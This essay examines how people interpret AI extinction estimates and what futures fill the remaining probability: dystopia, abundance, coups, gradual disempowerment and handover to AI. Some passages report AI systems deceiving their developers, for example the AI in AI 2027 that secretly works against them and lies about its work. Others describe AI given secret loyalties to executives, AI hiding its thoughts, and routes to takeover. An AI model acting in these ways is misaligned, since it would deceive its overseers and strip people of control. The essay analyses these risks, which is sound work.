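Other outlets stayed close to Hubinger's words. The New Indian Express' *'AI could kill us by decade-end'* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP, gave both the outcome and the time period. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* gave no time period in its headline or summary. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* gave both, but its subheading compared the risk with the New York Jets' chances of reaching the playoffs. Like the asteroid comparison, this makes the alternative sound ordinary, because a football team that misses the playoffs has just had another bad season.

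Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, thinks people using AI to hurt and oppress one another is much more likely than AI exterminating them, but he also hopes AI will improve everyone's life. The philosopher Sasha Mudd, in *The sirens of the AI apocalypse*, contrasts the feared disaster with the paradise some technology executives imagine.

The table covers headlines, summaries and opening paragraphs because many readers stop there. The ten pieces, chosen because they discuss the episode, are not a representative sample of the coverage.

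| Piece | Outcome | Period | Other outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axios | Human extinction | Next decade | None |
| CBS News | AI kills all humans | None | None |
| Tom's Hardware | AI kills all humans | Next 10 years | None |
| The New Indian Express | AI kills all humans | Next decade | None |
| Maxwell | AI kills all humans | Within 10 years | None |
| Leong | AI kills all humans | By 2036 | None |
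| The Irish Times | AI kills us all | By 2030 | "Almost 90 per cent" odds that humans still exist |
| Shendruk | AI kills all humans | Next decade, then "by 2030" | Harm that AI does already |
| Franzen | Human extinction | Next decade | People using AI against each other, or a better life |
| Mudd | AI kills us all | Within the decade | A technological utopia |

Six of the ten don't describe the other outcomes, and none of them states that life will otherwise go on as normal. Readers were left to make their own assumptions. The Irish Times came closest to describing the 90%, accurately saying that humans will still exist. But the column's headline also raises the question of whether to invest in a pension, and the answer depends on much more than whether humans exist. A pension is a good idea if the world of 2060 has retirement, money and prices that behave roughly as they do now. If machines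 do all the work, a pension may be pointless because everyone is rich, or inadequate because most people are poor.

A survey cited by Franzen suggests that many people were not expecting ordinary life to continue anyway. Blue Rose Research surveyed about 2,300 people, in a poll dated 9 September. 64% thought advanced AI was likely to threaten humanity's survival eventually, and 80% expected extensive job losses within five to ten years. So at least 16% expected the job losses but did not think the threat to survival was likely, and at most 20% expected neither.

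That is hard to reconcile with the Forecasting Research Institute's public panel, which in spring expected AI to matter little more than credit cards. Opinion may have moved sharply, as the journalist Joe Weisenthal thought, or the difference may come from the questions. Blue Rose is aligned with the Democratic Party, and a think tank had criticised its earlier AI polling for leading questions. People may also expect millions of others to lose their jobs while their own lives carry on much as before.

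### Experts who leave the rest blank

Experts usually state a risk without describing what happens otherwise. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has put the chance of extinction at 10–20%, and Elon Musk has gone as high as 20%. Axios printed both figures without describing the alternative. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page that accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, collects more such statements, including one from 2024 in which Hinton put the risk above 50%. A listener who subtracts Hinton's numbers from 100% gets anything from under 50% to 90%, but doesn't learn what sort of world he has in mind.

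Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK government's AI Security Institute, estimated in TIME in October 2026 that there is about a 50% chance that smarter-than-human AI kills us all. In his essay, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026), he compares our odds to a coin flip, and he opens with the possibility that everyone dies and the reasons to pause AI development now. Newsroom America's summary of the essay, *Media Monitor* (2026), lists four skills an AI would need to kill everyone (hacking, persuasion, hiding its thoughts, and coordinating with other AI agents) but does not cover how the survivors would live.

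Irving thinks that what people do in the next two to ten years will decide the outcome, and he wants them to stop building AI. His argument implies different kinds of surviving worlds. In some, governments pause AI, and life may stay fairly familiar while the pause lasts. In others, companies build superintelligence and it kills no one, which would change nearly everything. His coin-flip estimate doesn't show how likely he thinks each of these is.

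People can hold an estimate for years without working out what it implies. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is by someone who worked for an AI safety organisation and had a p(doom) of 5–15%, chosen "purely in a kind of emotional vibes way". The writer still didn't believe there was "much chance any of the really crazy stuff happens", and later put that down partly to wanting an emotionally bearable position.

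This is the closest thing in the coverage to a first-hand account of the status-quo reading, and it comes from someone who works on the subject. But "really crazy stuff" seems to have meant things like an AI escaping from a laboratory, and the writer may still have expected large but less dramatic changes. The estimate was also the writer's own, so this is not an example of someone misreading another person's estimate.

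### Experts who expect the rest to be good

Axios also quoted Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Taken literally, the other 75% covers everything from wonderful to merely bad, but the phrase can lead readers to assume that it means things go really, really well. Axios did not report a good outcome alongside either Amodei's figure or Musk's, so readers who assume one are adding it themselves.

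Mudd thinks some people in the industry imagine a paradise in great detail. She mentions Musk's plans for humanity to live on other planets, Sam Altman's talk of uploading his brain, and the investor Marc Andreessen's hope that we will become "technological supermen". She thinks disaster is much harder to picture, and borrows an idea from the philosopher Günther Anders, who wrote after Hiroshima that people could now make things whose effects they could not imagine. If she's right, someone who pictures only disaster or paradise will overlook everything in between, including the present.

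Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works on alignment at OpenAI, makes a more careful prediction of a good outcome. He wrote *You will be OK* for young LessWrong readers who were frightened about the future. He advises that if there is some probability X of doom that you can't affect, it is best to focus on the remaining "1-X". He points out that Americans and Russians grew up with a real chance of nuclear war and still went about their lives.

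Barak expects AI to bring a great deal of change very fast, "doom or not". He thinks centuries of progress may fit into decades, and that people might cure disease and end poverty and still feel nostalgic for the 2020s. He also accepts that the future could be much worse than the present, and tells his readers to prepare "for the weird". Taken alone, his advice sounds like the status-quo reading, because the nuclear war didn't happen and the people who had ignored it got the ordinary lives they had planned for.

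In an addendum of 1 January 2026, he said explicitly that he thinks the most likely outcome is a vast improvement in most people's lives, comparable to the improvement since pre-industrial times. He also offered being OK as a working hypothesis to live by day to day, even if it might be false. Several readers had complained that the title confused the prediction with the working hypothesis. One thought "act like you will be OK" was reasonable advice, but that nobody could honestly promise the outcome.

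When a reader compared young people's situation to that of hospice patients, Barak replied that nuclear war was a closer analogy but still a poor one, because it either happens or doesn't, "and if it doesn't you do not feel it at all". AI differs from an asteroid in that people already feel its effects and will go on feeling them, so he clearly doesn't assume that a future without doom would be familiar.

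Another reader objected that even nuclear war was never all or nothing. The reader argued that most people would probably have survived one, and that simple preparations such as larger food stocks would have saved many more. Governments neglected these preparations, the reader said, partly because everyone thought that either there would be no war or we would all die. Others doubted that food supplies would hold up so well. Barak answered that he was describing how people in American cities felt, and that policymakers should not have thought that way.

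Several readers who disagreed with Barak worried about futures in which people survive. One wrote that people regularly asked for advice about college and careers, and that the honest answer was "I don't know", apart from a warning against entry-level software work. An employee of MIRI, the research institute Yudkowsky founded, said that people can prepare for a bad economy if they know it's coming, but that preparing is much harder when experts can't rule out either slight automation or the automation of everything. Barak conceded that he had addressed only part of what people fear about AI, and perhaps not the most important part.

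Focusing on the "1-X" is good advice for someone who can do nothing about X, but it doesn't tell that person what to prepare for. Barak did consider one future without much change. If AGI takes more than 20 years, he wrote, investors may lose patience and AI may not matter very much for good or ill. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives that possibility more prominence in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, which tells anxious readers that transformative AI may not come for a long time, or even in their lifetimes. A reader who takes both men seriously has to choose a career that makes sense in several very different futures.

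### Experts who divide up the rest

Experts sometimes give a second number that shows what the remaining probability includes. In Undark's *Will Artificial Intelligence Kill Us All?* (2024), the journalist Brooke Borel asked Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, the question in its title. He guessed there was a 20% chance, then put the chance of some sort of catastrophe at about 70%. If the 70% includes the 20%, other catastrophes account for 50 of the 80 percentage points that a listener might have thought safe.

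Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026, published a fuller breakdown in April 2023, largely because people had misinterpreted some numbers he had mentioned on a podcast. *My views on "doom"* (Christiano, 2023) distinguishes between more than half of humanity dying and humanity having a bad future. It also treats AI takeover, in which AI systems that don't share our values end up governing the world, as a separate outcome. Christiano notes that a takeover need not kill anyone and might not even be terrible.

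He gave a 22% chance of an AI takeover. Of this, 15 points were for takeovers by AI that people build, and seven for takeovers by the smarter AI that those systems build in turn. He put the chance that most people die within ten years of "powerful" AI, meaning AI that makes human labour obsolete, at 20%. Eleven of these points involved a takeover and nine involved something else, such as a more destructive war. Finally, he gave a 46% chance that humanity has irreversibly ruined its future within those ten years. With a little subtraction, his figures form a partition:

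| Within ten years of powerful AI | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI takes over and most people die | 11% |
| AI takes over but most people survive the ten years | 11% |
| Most people die without an AI takeover | 9% |
| Most people survive and there is no takeover, but humanity ruins its future in another way | 15% |
| None of these | 54% |

Christiano's estimate of AI risk is 20%, 22% or 46%, depending on whether the question is about death, takeover or a ruined future. Someone who hears only the 20% and assumes the other 80% is safe overlooks 26 points of permanently bad futures, nearly a third of that 80%. Those futures include lasting dictatorships and, in his words, "driving ourselves crazy".

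The 54% is not an estimate of business as usual either. Christiano counts the ten years from the point when AI can replace human labour, so the 54% covers worlds that have such AI, unless he meant to include some chance that nobody ever builds it. He doesn't describe these worlds further. One reader, who thought disaster almost certain unless society changed radically, remarked that the worlds where things go well also look "radically different" from now.

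Other readers gave their own estimates. One put the chance of extinction by 2050 at 10% and p(doom) at 60%, so at least 50 points of the remaining 90% are also doom, either after 2050 or without extinction. Another gave 31% to doom, 36% to things being fine, and the remaining 33% to outcomes that fit neither description. Most people who give a p(doom) leave no room for futures they haven't thought of, or at least don't mention any.

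Christiano asks readers to treat all his figures as having "0.5 significant figures", and says he might answer 33% one day and 66% another. Only the 15% was closely related to his job, and he didn't recommend relying even on that. The estimates are also more than three years old. He still distinguished loss of control from mass death when he joined OpenAI's board, writing that if companies build superintelligence without better alignment, he expects humanity to lose control of it permanently, in which case "most people could die".

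### Whether the numbers are worth having

If a p(doom) has no basis, neither does 100% minus that number. Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign", since there are no past cases to base it on. She quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that forecasters have no special knowledge, evidence or models that make their hunches about this more credible than anyone else's. In her view, averaging such guesses doesn't help, because the average is baseless too.

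She also thinks the numbers distract people from harm that AI is already doing. The AI Incident Database, which relies on public reports, has recorded over 1,600 incidents, including one in which scammers used faked videos of Canada's prime minister to take nearly $1 million from an 86-year-old woman. If the estimated chance of extinction is 10%, the other 90% includes all such harm.

Some of the people who give these estimates acknowledge that they are imprecise. Hinton told CNN that anyone who puts a number on the risk is "just making a wild guess". Irving uses 50% to convey that several basic disputes about AI remain open, not as a precise estimate. Axios reports that inside AI companies, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty.

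Not knowing the probability doesn't make the risk small. People who have no grounds for saying 10% also can't claim that ordinary life is nearly certain to continue, and governments still have to decide what to allow. The mathematician Timothy Gowers takes roughly this position in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026). He doesn't know how worried he ought to be, but he wants more people to think about the risk because the stakes are so high. He points out that cutting the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save over eight million lives on average.

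That reply justifies taking the risk seriously, but it doesn't support any particular estimate or help a government decide whether to accept a 5% risk and refuse a 20% one. Rough numbers can still reveal a disagreement. Christiano and a reader both thought AI takeover was a serious danger, but when they compared the chance of disaster if efforts to prevent it were absent or ineffective, he said about 50% and the reader said at least 95%. They soon discovered that they had slightly different conditions in mind, but Christiano still thought they had a real disagreement about how hard the problem is. The reader who set aside 33% for the unexpected had reached estimates close to Christiano's, but thought the most likely explanation was that such numbers carry little information.

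In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist and columnist Tim Harford (2026) makes a different complaint, that if a forecast of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to check it. He explains that the psychologist Philip Tetlock made forecasters accountable by having them predict something measurable by a fixed date, then waiting to see who was right. Tetlock is now involved in the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI systems also forecast smaller disasters, such as the loss of a thousand lives, because people can check those forecasts. The AI forecasters put the chance of AI killing about a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050.

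Even a correct forecast may not help. Harford retells a story from Kees van der Heijden's 1996 book on scenario planning, about strategists at a large maker of mainframes, the room-sized computers that companies once shared. They had carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power, in millions of instructions per second, but had not thought seriously about what sort of machines would supply it in the 1980s and 1990s. Their forecast might have been perfect, but they still couldn't have learned from it that customers would want laptops and game consoles.

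Harford uses the story to ask whether swapping p(doom) estimates is a good way to start a conversation about AI. The story also shows something very like the status-quo reading, because the strategists had a number without a description of the future it referred to, and apparently assumed that future would resemble their existing business. Harford suggests that they should have thrown away their graphs and hired a science-fiction writer. They could also have kept the graphs and asked how much of the demand would go to mainframes and how much to smaller machines, much as Christiano divided up his estimate.

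## Futures without catastrophe in which AI changes the world

Anyone dividing up the remaining probability, as Christiano did, needs some idea of what the other futures are. Barak, who told young readers they would be OK, had drawn up a list of possible futures in 2023 with Scott Aaronson, another computer scientist.

### Aaronson and Barak's five worlds

Aaronson and Barak, in *Five Worlds of AI*, describe one world in which AI kills everyone and four in which it doesn't:

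| World | What AI is like | What happens to people |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Fizzle | Runs out of steam fairly soon | Some jobs change, but the effects are limited |
| Futurama | Does much of what experts do now, and remains a tool | Poverty falls and most people are better off |
| AI-Dystopia | As in Futurama | Mass surveillance and job losses, and a tiny elite grows rich |
| Singularia | Improves itself without human help, like an alien civilisation | AIs act as benevolent gods and provide unlimited abundance |
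| Paperclipalypse | As in Singularia | Everyone dies |

Of Aaronson and Barak's five possible worlds, an estimate of the chance of Paperclipalypse covers only one. The remaining probability is split among the other four, and only AI-Fizzle could pass for business as usual. LessWrong's *AI-Fizzle* defines it as a future in which nobody ever creates transformative AI. Aaronson and Barak compare it to nuclear power, which excited people at first but still hasn't fulfilled most of its promise.

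Paperclipalypse is most like Singularia. In both, AI no longer needs human data, hardware or energy to grow stronger, and they differ only in how the AI treats people. If such an AI arrived and spared everyone, people would live in Singularia, the world on the list least like the present.

Futurama and AI-Dystopia also share their technical assumptions. Aaronson and Barak admit that people might disagree about which of the two a future is, just as some people now emphasise the billions whom technology has lifted out of poverty and others emphasise the inequality that remains. One reader wanted a sixth world, in which life changes fast and dramatically but people disagree about whether it changes for the better. The physicist John Preskill asked where a world in which we all become cyborgs would fit. Aaronson replied that it probably belonged to Singularia, AI-Dystopia or Futurama, depending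 on whether one sees life as a cyborg as heaven, hell or neither.

Aaronson and Barak chose their five worlds as extreme cases, and they expect that the real future could mix several of them or move from one to another. They didn't assign probabilities, but users of the forecasting site Metaculus did, in a question about 2050 titled *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024). In August 2025 its 245 forecasters gave Futurama 29.9%, AI-Dystopia 26.3% and Singularia 18.3%. That left at most 25.5% for AI-Fizzle, even if nobody expected Paperclipalypse. These forecasts are weak evidence, since nobody can check them for decades and someone will then have to decide whether the world looks more like Futurama or AI-Dystopia. Still, the forecasters clearly did not think that avoiding extinction meant life would continue as usual.

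The kind of future people expect if humanity survives also affects what they want governments to do. Aaronson and Barak think that regulation hardly matters if AI fizzles. They think governments would need antitrust rules to stop a few companies or states from controlling AI, and perhaps trials before mass deployment, as with drugs, to keep Futurama from turning into AI-Dystopia. A voter who assumes that life will stay ordinary unless AI causes extinction has no reason to ask for either measure.

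### Growth that feeds on itself

The abundance in Futurama and Singularia would have to come from much faster growth. A company that builds a second factory today needs a second workforce, and the number of people grows slowly. Robots that could build and run factories would remove that limit, because the factories could make more robots to work in them. AI that did research would speed up growth further by designing better robots and AI.

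*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a forecast written as a month-by-month story, considers how fast a fully robotic economy run by superintelligence could grow. The present world economy doubles about every 20 years. Car factories need less than a year to produce cars that together weigh about as much as the factory, so the forecast suggests that a robotic economy might also reproduce itself in less than a year. If it took exactly a year and put half its output into expansion, it would grow by 50% a year and double in under two years.

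The five forecasters suspect this is too slow, because some plants and insects double in weeks. In their story, the growth rate rises by a factor of roughly 30 within a few years, which would cut the doubling time from 20 years to about eight months.

The early stages would be much less dramatic. The United States builds about a million cars a month, and the forecasters estimate that converting a tenth of its car factories might yield 100,000 robots a month. At that rate, it would take about 140 years to build one for each of America's roughly 170 million workers. Even at a million a month, the rate their scenario reaches by mid-2028, it would take 14 years. Robots can transform the economy quickly only if many of them build more robot factories.

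Automated research can run out of things to discover, as *AI 2027* explains with an example. If people would exhaust a line of research in five to ten years, AI that made progress a hundred times faster would exhaust it in 18 to 37 days, and progress would then stall. Faster research would reach the same limits sooner, so its effect depends greatly on how much is left to discover.

Many people doubt that growth could be nearly this fast. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* quotes one expert on the "enormous inertia in the real world", and reports that Kokotajlo now gives later dates himself. But growth doesn't have to be explosive to end business as usual. At the 10% a year in Jones's model, the economy would be 17 times its present size after 30 years, while at today's rate it would not quite triple.

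Growth also doesn't determine who benefits. The same factories could supply everyone with medicine and housing, or supply one government with an army.

### Power in a few hands

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, of the research group Forethought, argue that people who seized power in the past needed many others to help them, and that AI could replace those helpers. The need for human help protects against coups, because soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can leak a plan or carry it out badly. Aaronson and Barak list the loss of this protection among the things that make AI-Dystopia a dystopia.

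*AI 2027* describes several ways people could use AI to seize power, the simplest of which is a military coup. An arms race could lead a country to deploy drones and robots until they are stronger than its human forces. What soldiers are willing to fight for would then matter much less, and whoever controls the AI that designs and pilots the machines would hold power.

A few executives and security staff might secretly train a company's AI to be loyal to them while it appears to obey everyone else. If the company uses this AI to build the next one, it can pass the loyalty on, until secretly loyal systems run much of the government and the army. A chief executive could also gain control through the job itself. If an AI's rules tell it to obey the chief executive, he could order it to make its successors obey him personally, which would probably be legal.

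A group with better AI than its opponents might take power without force. It could get superb advice on alliances and campaigns, deny that advice to its rivals, and end up ruling what looks like a democracy. AI could fake the elections, or shape public opinion so well that the group wouldn't need to fake them. Ordinary people might notice very little, at least at first. Such a regime could last far longer than past dictatorships, because a ruler with loyal AI wouldn't have to rely on generals or police chiefs who might turn against him.

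The best reason to doubt all this is that a company able to make AI loyal to one person could probably also make it loyal to the law. Developers could test military AI to make sure it won't help with a coup, and train research AI not to help anyone secretly change its successors' goals. In *AI 2027*, the executives and officials who run the leading AI project let one another read all their conversations with the AI. Some consider taking over the world but worry that their allies or the AI would betray them. Kokotajlo and his colleagues think many people would push for such safeguards and some powerful people would resist them, but they don't know which side would win.

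A dictator needs AI that follows orders, so a permanent dictatorship becomes more likely as AI becomes less likely to escape control. A breakthrough that made AI reliably obedient might halve someone's p(doom) while also raising the odds of such a dictatorship.

### Losing influence without a coup

People could also lose control of their societies without anyone seizing power. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because institutions depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas spread only if people find them worth repeating. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to serve people.

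People could hand decisions over to AI without anyone intending that outcome. A company that keeps human managers may lose business to one that replaces them, and a government that takes months to debate each decision may fall behind one that lets AI decide. *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a similar observation from an OpenAI employee who posts as roon. Roon wrote that an organisation, whatever its original goal, ends up "giving more of oneself" to AI because doing so has been the best predictor of success.

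Economic losses can lead to political ones. If wages disappear, the government loses the taxes on them and comes to depend on AI companies for revenue. *AI 2027* compares such a state to a poor country with giant oil fields. Rulers who live on oil money can often ignore their citizens, because the money comes in whether or not the citizens are educated, healthy or content. Companies that pay most of a country's taxes could also expect a large say in its laws.

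A slow process gives people time to notice and respond. While they still have votes and property, they could tax AI companies heavily, share out the proceeds, and reserve some decisions for humans. Retired people show that a group can stop working and keep a great deal of political influence. However, they live in countries that still need workers, most of whom expect to retire one day. Nobody knows whether voters would keep their influence in a country that needed no workers.

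Kulveit and colleagues consider humanity's permanent loss of influence an existential catastrophe, even if it happens peacefully. Someone who counts only extinction as doom would include that outcome in the probability of no doom, along with benign scenarios such as Aaronson and Barak's "Futurama".

### Handing over control on purpose

Some people think that humanity should deliberately hand control to AI. An employee of a large AI company told the writer Ruxandra Teslo that once someone builds superintelligence, the only future he can see is permanent rule by an AI, which he hopes will be benevolent. He didn't prefer this future, but thought it much better than everyone dying. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) reports that many people she has met in San Francisco see it as one of the better outcomes. Critics call the idea "handoverism".

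The case for handing control to an AI is that it would make better decisions than people do if it understood the world far better than any government and reliably wanted what was good for people. Teslo reads Scott Alexander as favouring a version he calls "God", in which people ask a godlike AI to arrange the world as it sees fit once they are convinced it is fully aligned.

Teslo doesn't see how anyone could establish that an AI was benevolent enough for this. She also asks what democracy would mean in such a world and when most of humanity would have agreed to it. Nobody has given her a satisfying account of how people would be useful to one another once AI did all the work, and she thinks the promised utopia looks much closer to a dystopia. Her first objection seems the most serious, since a mistake about the AI's motives might be impossible to correct after the handover.

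It is hard to tell how many people support an AI handover. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community does, with more support inside the AI companies, and adds that the public strongly opposes it. The estimate is one person's impression, published when Teslo had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks. Amodei has rejected the suggestion that he or Anthropic wants a handover. Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, has also rejected the idea.

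Finding an alternative to handing control to AI is the harder problem. Barak wants people to stay in charge by using AI to monitor other AI and keeping well-behaved systems strong enough to contain the rest. He thinks that on the present course this would fail and people would quickly lose control. Mowshowitz agrees, and says that apart from not building superintelligence, every alternative he knows of is either worse than a handover or too unstable to last.

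If Mowshowitz is right, people no longer run the world in almost every future where they survive superintelligence. Globaia's *How It Could Go* gives a similar impression. It places 26 ways that people and AI might coexist, and eight ways that AI might take over, on a chart of how much control people keep and how well they fare. Most of the 34 involve giving up control. But the number of scenarios doesn't measure their probability, and a different author could easily have thought of more futures with people in charge.

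### An ordinary life after the slowdown in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* has two endings. In 2027, researchers at a fictional American company called OpenBrain find signs that its best AI is secretly working against them, and in October a whistleblower leaks their memo to the press. In one ending, the company carries on anyway, and AI kills everyone by the middle of 2030. The more hopeful ending combines growth, concentrated power and dependence on AI.

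In the other, a committee of executives and officials votes 6–4 to slow down. Researchers catch the AI lying about its work, shut it down, and build a less capable replacement that reasons in plain English so they can read its thoughts. They use it to develop better ones. The slowdown is short because China's leading company is close behind. Superintelligence arrives in April 2028, about six months after the vote.

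AI does not exterminate anybody in this ending. By 2030, an ordinary person's life has changed in these ways:

| Part of life | What has changed |
|---|---|
| Work | AI and robots are taking over almost all of it, and some people do makeshift government jobs |
| Income | A generous basic income replaces wages, and poverty ends even in developing countries |
| Health | Cures exist for many diseases, after a period when new medicines arrived every week |
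| Surroundings | Cities are clean and safe, robots are everywhere, and flying cars exist |
| Wealth | Everyone has enough, but investors in AI have pulled far ahead, and scarce goods such as Manhattan penthouses are further out of reach |
| Advice | A superintelligent adviser on the phone answers questions about life plans, honestly except on certain topics |
| Policing | A superintelligent surveillance system watches for crime, and mostly limits itself to that |
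| Government | Countries are joining a world government that carries the United Nations' name and is obviously under American control |
| Meaning | Many people settle for consumption and entertainment, and others turn to religion or reject consumerism |

Someone who heard in 2026 that AI posed a 10% risk of extinction, and assumed this meant a 90% chance of ordinary life, would be surprised by a future in which humanity survived but AI changed the world. In that future, a 25-year-old who had trained as an accountant would probably be healthy and comfortable but have no prospect of a career.

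Kokotajlo and his colleagues don't recommend this course and say that the ending makes optimistic assumptions about alignment. It also makes the strong assumption that AI manages the loss of jobs so skilfully that people are happy to be replaced. A story with this many details is very unlikely to come true exactly as written. Its five writers tried to write the most plausible version in which people stay in control, so it is better evidence of what they mean by survival than of what will happen.

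People may not even stay in control. At the end of the scenario, the committee of 10 to 20 executives and officials that oversees the AI could still overrule any elected government. *AI 2027* leaves open whether its members give up that power to Congress and eventually the public, or use it to end democracy for good. By 2030 the members probably know which, but a citizen with a basic income and a flying car might be unable to tell whether an existential catastrophe had already happened.

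Thomas Larsen, one of the five writers, helped present "AI 2040", a plan for a different course, in July 2026. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that it calls for the United States and China to agree on a verified slowdown, stretching a transition that might otherwise take one year to perhaps a decade. The extra time is meant to reduce the risks of losing control, mass unemployment, and power ending up with a few companies and countries. Even under the plan, only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s. Larsen told Axios that the world is on track for a "really scary status quo". He meant the race between companies, which would end business as usual even if policy stayed the same.

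### Surviving and falling short

Futures without a catastrophe can also differ enormously in how good they are. MacAskill and Trammell (2025), in *The basic case for better futures*, express this with a simple model in which the expected value of the future is roughly

S × F

S, for "surviving", is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century. F, for "flourishing", is how good the future will be on average if we survive. It is easiest to measure F as a share of the best future people could realistically achieve.

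Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and the future if it survives is worth, on average, 10% of the best achievable. The expected value of the future is then 8% of the best achievable. Removing every risk of catastrophe would raise it to 10%, while doubling the average value of the futures in which people survive would raise it to 16%. MacAskill concludes that improving those futures deserves roughly as much priority as making survival more likely, although he thinks improving them is probably harder.

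The argument depends on F being low. In Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, MacAskill writes that if we survive, we will probably get a future only a small fraction as good as it could have been. *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, a reader's account of the essays, gives the example of whether future people have the right moral views about digital beings. If AI systems can suffer, and people keep billions of them as property, every human could live in comfort while the world as a whole went badly wrong.

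Someone who thinks a world where everyone is healthy and free is already close to the best possible might put F much higher, at 90%. Someone who thinks value keeps adding up as more happy lives are lived across more planets would disagree, because a future in which humanity stays on Earth would miss nearly all of that value, however pleasant it was. If F is 90% and S is still 80%, the expected value is 72%. Removing the risk of catastrophe would then add 18 percentage points, while perfecting the surviving futures would add only eight, which reverses the priority.

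Another reply is that survivors, unlike the dead, can correct their mistakes. People once accepted slavery and later abolished it, so a disappointing future might improve over the centuries. In "Persistent Path-Dependence", an essay in the series, MacAskill answers that advanced AI could let whoever holds power make their values and institutions permanent. A constitution enforced by AI that never dies or changes its goals would be far harder to reform than any written so far. The prospects for improvement therefore depend heavily on how concentrated power becomes.

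### Which of these futures count as doom

Several of these futures fall on either side of the line, depending on how the speaker defines doom:

| Future | If doom means extinction | If doom includes a permanent loss of humanity's prospects or control |
|---|---|---|
| Abundance under elected governments | Not doom | Not doom |
| Permanent dictatorship backed by AI | Not doom | Usually doom, though a few humans keep control |
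| Gradual, permanent loss of influence | Not doom | Doom |
| Willing handover to benevolent AI | Not doom | Doom if losing control is enough, but its supporters would call it a success |
| Comfortable survival far short of what was possible | Not doom | Not doom, unless the loss is nearly total |

All five futures fall within the remaining probability under the narrow definition of catastrophe. The broad definition excludes up to three of them, which leaves futures that are better on average but no more like the present.

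In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion about why people's p(doom) wasn't higher, one person put the chance of AI killing us this century at roughly 40% and gave several reasons for not going higher. It might be impossible to create a species far more intelligent than our own. AI might understand what we want and give it to us, or the world might slow down long enough to solve alignment. Life could stay fairly ordinary if such a species were impossible, and for a while if the world slowed down, but not if AI gave everyone what they wanted.

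Another participant put the chance of a sudden takeover followed by mass killing in the single digits, and gave a higher figure for extinction or disempowerment from any cause, especially over very long periods. In the future this participant considered most likely, people eventually retired from all jobs. Readers asked how long biological humans would survive in that world, and how long any of them could still change its direction. One reader thought that even slightly misaligned AI could eliminate nearly all of that future's value, which would be an existential catastrophe without a sudden extinction. Another suggested that people would stay competitive by copying human brains into computers, but the participant expected ordinary AI to surpass humans at almost everything before that became possible.

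The respondents were a handful of enthusiasts, so their answers don't show what most forecasters expect. But the futures they hoped for had little in common with the present, except those in which superhuman AI arrives late or never.

A few people would instead count fewer futures as doom. Teslo has overheard people in San Francisco say it would be acceptable for all humans to disappear if something better replaced them. One of Aaronson and Barak's readers took the milder position that what matters is whether the future contains beings, human or not, with interesting and joyful lives. On that view, some futures in which humans die out would not be doom.

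## The argument that life without catastrophe would stay close to normal

In most of the futures described so far, AI soon does much of what people do now. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who think nobody has good grounds for giving a p(doom), doubt that this will happen soon. If they're right, someone who hears "10% doom" and pictures ordinary life in the other 90% will be roughly correct about the next decade or two, whatever the forecaster meant.

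*AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, makes this argument while accepting that AI's abilities will probably keep increasing. It argues that new abilities only begin a long process, and that the pace of the rest depends on how fast people and institutions change.

### From a new method to a changed society

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns them into products. In adoption, a person or firm decides to use a product. In diffusion, use spreads more widely, and firms, habits and laws change to fit it. Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, give software examples: a language model, then an AI code editor, then individuals making simple apps for themselves, and then extreme personalisation.

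Developing a product is slow when its mistakes can do serious harm. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better technology allowed more realistic driving, which supplied better data. That took over two decades because a car's mistakes can kill people. Tests can also miss serious faults. A sepsis-prediction tool from the company Epic seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

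People may also have a product and hardly use it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor add that almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of its users chose them on any given day.

Their main example of slow diffusion is electricity, which did little for measured productivity until nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little from it until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. If AI took as long after the release of ChatGPT in 2022, the gains would show up in the early 2060s.

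Faster invention wouldn't remove the later delays. Even if AI designed better AI, putting it to use would still have to wait for drug trials, new laws and managers willing to reorganise. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think that neither a disappointing new model nor a dramatic breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their thesis.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, which also produced *AI 2027*, disputes the claims that advanced AI would spread slowly and that its progress has strict speed limits. The comparison with electricity does have a weakness, because AI that could do everything a good manager does might reorganise the firms that use it, whereas an electric motor couldn't redesign a factory. Such AI still couldn't make a five-year drug trial finish in one year or force a legislature to vote.

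### What "normal" leaves room for

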